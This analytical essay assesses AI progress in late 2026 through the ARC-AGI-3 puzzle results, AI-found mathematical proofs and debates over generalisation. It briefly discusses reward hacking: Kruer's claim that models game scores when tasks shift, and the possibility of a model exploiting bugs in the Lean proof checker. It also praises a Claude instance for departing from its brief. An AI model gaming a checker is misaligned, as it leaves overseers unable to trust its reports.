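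The foundation changed its human baseline during this period. It had originally used the second-best human player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let one unlucky early choice dominate a player's score. Although scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable, a more forgiving baseline can't plausibly account for a rise from 0.4% to 62.7%.

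Astra remains expensive. Its best run cost at least $171 per game, given that at most 110 of the games are unpublished. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from what it could remember. In the standard setup, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward, and it developed a compact shorthand for them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. The other setup preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations automatically. There, Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to "none". Since it could find the rules when its memory was better, most of its failures in the standard setup were probably failures to keep track of what it had found out.

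The cause of the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra is less clear. Twenty-five games are public, and players had submitted nearly a million scorecards on them, so a developer had plenty of practice material and could have generated more games of the same type. Some of the ability also existed before Astra. In July, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public games for $2,986. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho lets a model request a working simulation of the game, tested against what has happened so far, and plan with it. But Tycho's designers could refine it on the same 25 games, so its score is weaker evidence of performance on new games than Astra's.

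### Did success on one version carry over?

At first sight, progress on one version of the test did not carry over to the next. Models that did well on version 1 scored almost nothing on version 2. Version 2 was nearly solved by the time version 3 appeared, but scores on the new version again fell below 1%. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained models for each format in turn without making them better at novel tasks.

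But the designers build each version to expose what current models can't do, so a low score on the first day partly reflects how they chose the tasks. Davis made the opposite complaint about Alexander, who had retested only the prompts that an older model got wrong. To measure fairly how well gains carry over to new tasks, someone would have to invent a new kind of puzzle without checking how models do on it, then test several generations of models on the day the puzzle is released.

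The time to reach a high score is more encouraging, falling from about five years for version 1 to 11 months for version 2 and six months for version 3. Developers may have become faster at producing practice material, or the models may need less of it. Either way, Astra had seen neither the games nor their rules before, and it worked out the rules. In the formula for overall error, its error on unfamiliar tasks fell a long way, at least for tasks of this type. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed, predictable mechanics and a definite end, unlike most of the real world.

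### Theorems that nobody had proved

A puzzle may resemble one in the training data. Research mathematics offers a stronger guarantee of novelty. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 used ten problems whose authors had solved them but never published the answers. OpenAI judged that at least five of its model's attempts were probably right, and withdrew its claim that a sixth was. But The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way, which the rules forbade, and hadn't kept clear records.

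On October 6, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open math problems, which had no known answers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. This matters because a program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof requires an argument.

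One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin range of values just below 1, which narrows as the zero's imaginary part grows.

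On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several programs had checked the proof. Two of these programs have been mathematically proven not to accept a false proof.

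These results refute the claim that language models only reproduce what they have seen, because no training set, however large, could have contained proofs that didn't yet exist. They don't establish how the models found the proofs, or how much their success depended on their training data.

### Old methods or new ones?

A model could prove a new theorem using only methods already published, and much of the evidence suggests that this is what models do. The proof of the 7/8 result introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but its main contribution is to make two existing methods work together. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart,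 and he called both solutions deeply creative.

Combining known methods is hard because there are so many possible combinations. Suppose a field has 1,000 standard techniques and a proof needs five of them in the right order. There are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, over 30 times the number of tokens in MAI-Thinking-1's corpus, so the corpus could include only a tiny fraction of them. If a model finds a sequence that solves a problem nobody has solved before, coverage of the individual techniques can't explain its success. As Sauer says, mathematicians too are supposed to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

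One proof also suggests that models can produce more original work. In October, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction, in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). This was her impression on the first night, but she knows the existing codes as well as anyone.

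Claude has also departed from its instructions to good effect. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic engineer, ran a large Claude session on the Riemann hypothesis in which one copy of Claude briefed another to develop an idea about zeros off the critical line. *How the one-half result was found*, published by Anthropic, includes the second copy's transcript, which covers three and a half hours and shows no internet use. The copy found that the idea led nowhere, then turned the same mathematical object around and got a different result by a route the brief hadn't suggested.

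Two days after the Riemann proof, Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques or concepts. It was too early to tell, because Lean can certify that the proof's 17 million lines are valid, but people have to understand them before they can say how much is new. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, had already acknowledged in September that models could solve major problems in many fields. He did so in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 medalists that also criticizes the companies. In November, he ranked three new results by how far people had "digested" them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as code, though he could see that it drew on large parts of known number theory.

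### What did the training data supply?

The proofs depend heavily on earlier human work. Marcus stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics in Lean that many people built over years. Few other fields have a comparable library. Claude also used decades of number theory, which it presumably learned mostly in pretraining.

But older models must have been trained on much of the same number theory. GPT-4 fell far short of these results, so the text can't have been sufficient. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and lower pretraining loss could all have contributed since then, and no published experiment separates their effects on mathematics.

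At least one ingredient of the Riemann proof was too recent for pretraining. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which starts with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 about a version of an older method by the mathematician Stepanov and ends with the complete proof on November 16. A large training run takes months, so Claude almost certainly learned of the announcement from Alpöge or from its own reading during the work. It then helped extend an idea that was at most six weeks old.

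### How much was due to the mathematician?

In his letter, Alpöge says the plan was his. He had the idea of combining two different insights from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to a setting where they might apply to the original problem. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. For example, Claude chose the length of a crucial chain of constructions, and Alpöge expected that choice to astonish other mathematicians. He works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to credit Claude generously, but he would also benefit from claiming such an important discovery for himself.

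Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. He may be right, but nobody has tried giving Claude the same starting material on its own. The October results are better evidence. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. The 7/8 result was one of the exceptions. People did choose the problems, but expert guidance can't explain a few hundred results that came from one prompt each.

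OpenAI's results have a different weakness, which is that successes selected after the fact can look more impressive than they are. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and the rest may have been systematically harder for it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this weakness, because people had named the hypothesis for decades as the problem to watch. Shortly before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. It is therefore hard to attribute the October results to human guidance or the Riemann proof to a lucky choice of problem. We don't yet have a result from a single prompt on a problem of that stature that was named in advance.

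The 9% figure also partly answers one of Marcus's complaints about the October release, that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the failure rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company published statistics on the problems attempted. Marcus's complaint about the training still stands, and it matters more here. He wrote that the model could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or could come from a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality at all. If OpenAI had generated millions of practice theorems, both the model's successes and their limits would be easier to explain.

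### What does a proof checker add?

A checker can turn occasional success into reliable results. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing at least one, which the checker then picks out.

Brute force of this kind doesn't seem to explain most of the October results. According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is far too little for hundreds of long attempts at each problem. Checking could still have been essential earlier, during reinforcement learning.

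More than half of the October results also came without a complete Lean proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed to be retracted, while several without one have. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first four days. Three withdrawals among roughly 216 uncertified results is a low rate, though four days is a short time to find errors in hundreds of papers. If the rate stays low, the model can often produce a correct argument even when no program has verified all of it. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it decided which attempts to release, so some of the reliability may come from the filtering.

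### Do models work only near what they have trained on?

Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that models generalize well only to tasks very similar to those in their training. He thinks developers can teach a model almost any task with a clear measure of success, but that small changes to the task lead to failure or to reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing what the developer wanted. He considers pure mathematics the best case because a theorem is already a precise specification that experts have examined for decades. Most jobs lack such a specification, and writing one can take more effort than doing the work. He says processor projects have about three engineers specifying and validating for every one designing.

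The claim about neighborhoods depends on what "near" means. If the Riemann hypothesis lies near the theorems in Claude's training, the neighborhood is enormous and the restriction hardly matters. Kruer could reasonably reply that proving theorems is one kind of task and that the hypothesis is a very hard example of it. A model can solve problems much harder than those in its training that are still the same kind of task, and the mathematics of 2026 is mainly evidence about difficulty.

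ARC-AGI-3 provides more evidence about how models handle new kinds of tasks. Its players don't get a specification, so Astra had to work out the goal of each game for itself. This is evidence against the view that models can only do tasks very close to their training data, but not against Kruer's point about clear measures of success, because every game has such a measure and a developer can use it in training.

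His warning about faulty checkers also has some basis, since bugs in Lean have let false proofs through. But the programmer who wrote one of the two proven checkers says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless asked to (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Reward hacking is no longer a serious possibility for the Riemann proof.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues for a different limit, that language models can't invent new kinds of causes. When Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet in the 1840s to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he was using a familiar kind of cause, and observers found Neptune. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain the orbit of Mercury, but it wasn't there. General relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new kind of cause, the curving of space and time by mass.

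Astra's success resembles the discovery of Neptune. It inferred hidden mechanisms from their effects, but the designers had built those mechanisms from simple notions such as objects, movement and counting. The new code in the Unique Games proof is an invention, but the conjecture already stated what had to be proved. In neither case did a model notice that every familiar kind of explanation failed and propose a new kind. Zahavy's claim therefore remains unrefuted in 2026 mostly because nobody has tested it. A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1915 and ask it to explain Mercury's orbit. Success would refute the claim, but failure would be ambiguous, because so little text survives from that period that the model would be weak in general.

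Even if Zahavy is right, models could do a great deal of science, because most human researchers never introduce a new kind of cause either.

### Fields where nothing checks the answer

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat that didn't generalize to much else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes code and answers questions about tax law. But Marcus is mainly concerned with whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at tax law, and Claude's ability to do both doesn't show that it does.

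A single training system can work in several fields. The OpenAI team whose model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal checking, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The Decoder reports that the same reinforcement learning system helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. However, each of these models may still have needed practice in its own field.

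Two studies from 2025 measure transfer more directly. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved much at other tasks. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using two different methods. The gains spread to other kinds of task when the model was trained with reinforcement learning, but it often lost some of its general abilities when it was trained to imitate worked solutions.

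Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning in six areas and tested each model on all of them. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved even when a model was trained in a different area. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer, improved substantially only when a model was trained on that kind of task. This suggests that pretraining on text about a field may help a model apply skills it learns elsewhere to that field, even if the text alone doesn't make the model good at it.

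Both studies used small open models, and nearly all their tests had an answer key. That is hard to avoid, since progress is difficult to score in fields where no program can check the answers. Researchers could train a model on mathematics alone and ask experts to compare its legal advice or historical arguments with the original model's, without telling them which is which. They could also compare the two models' forecasts, which no program can check at the time but which can be scored once the outcomes are known. No study has yet made such a comparison for models as strong as those of late 2026.

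OpenAI's papers allow a small natural comparison, because Lean can check whether an argument is valid but not whether a reader can follow it. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that she needed an AI to read it, and she found its citations often irrelevant, even though the same model had solved one of the hardest problems in her field. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof. In these cases, the model excelled at the part a computer can check but didn't do the rest as well. But OpenAI may not have tried very hard to improve the writing, and it has promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

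In November 2026, Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, partly because of the progress in mathematics. He was assuming that this progress would carry over to AI research, which lies somewhere between mathematics and law. A new training method gets a score, but the experiment may take days on expensive computers, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If 1% of a model's ideas are good, a laboratory that can test 500 of them will almost certainly find a good one, while a laboratory that can test only ten has about a 10% chance. With only ten tests, the model has to be good at judging which ideas are worth trying, and training with a proof checker gives it little practice at that.
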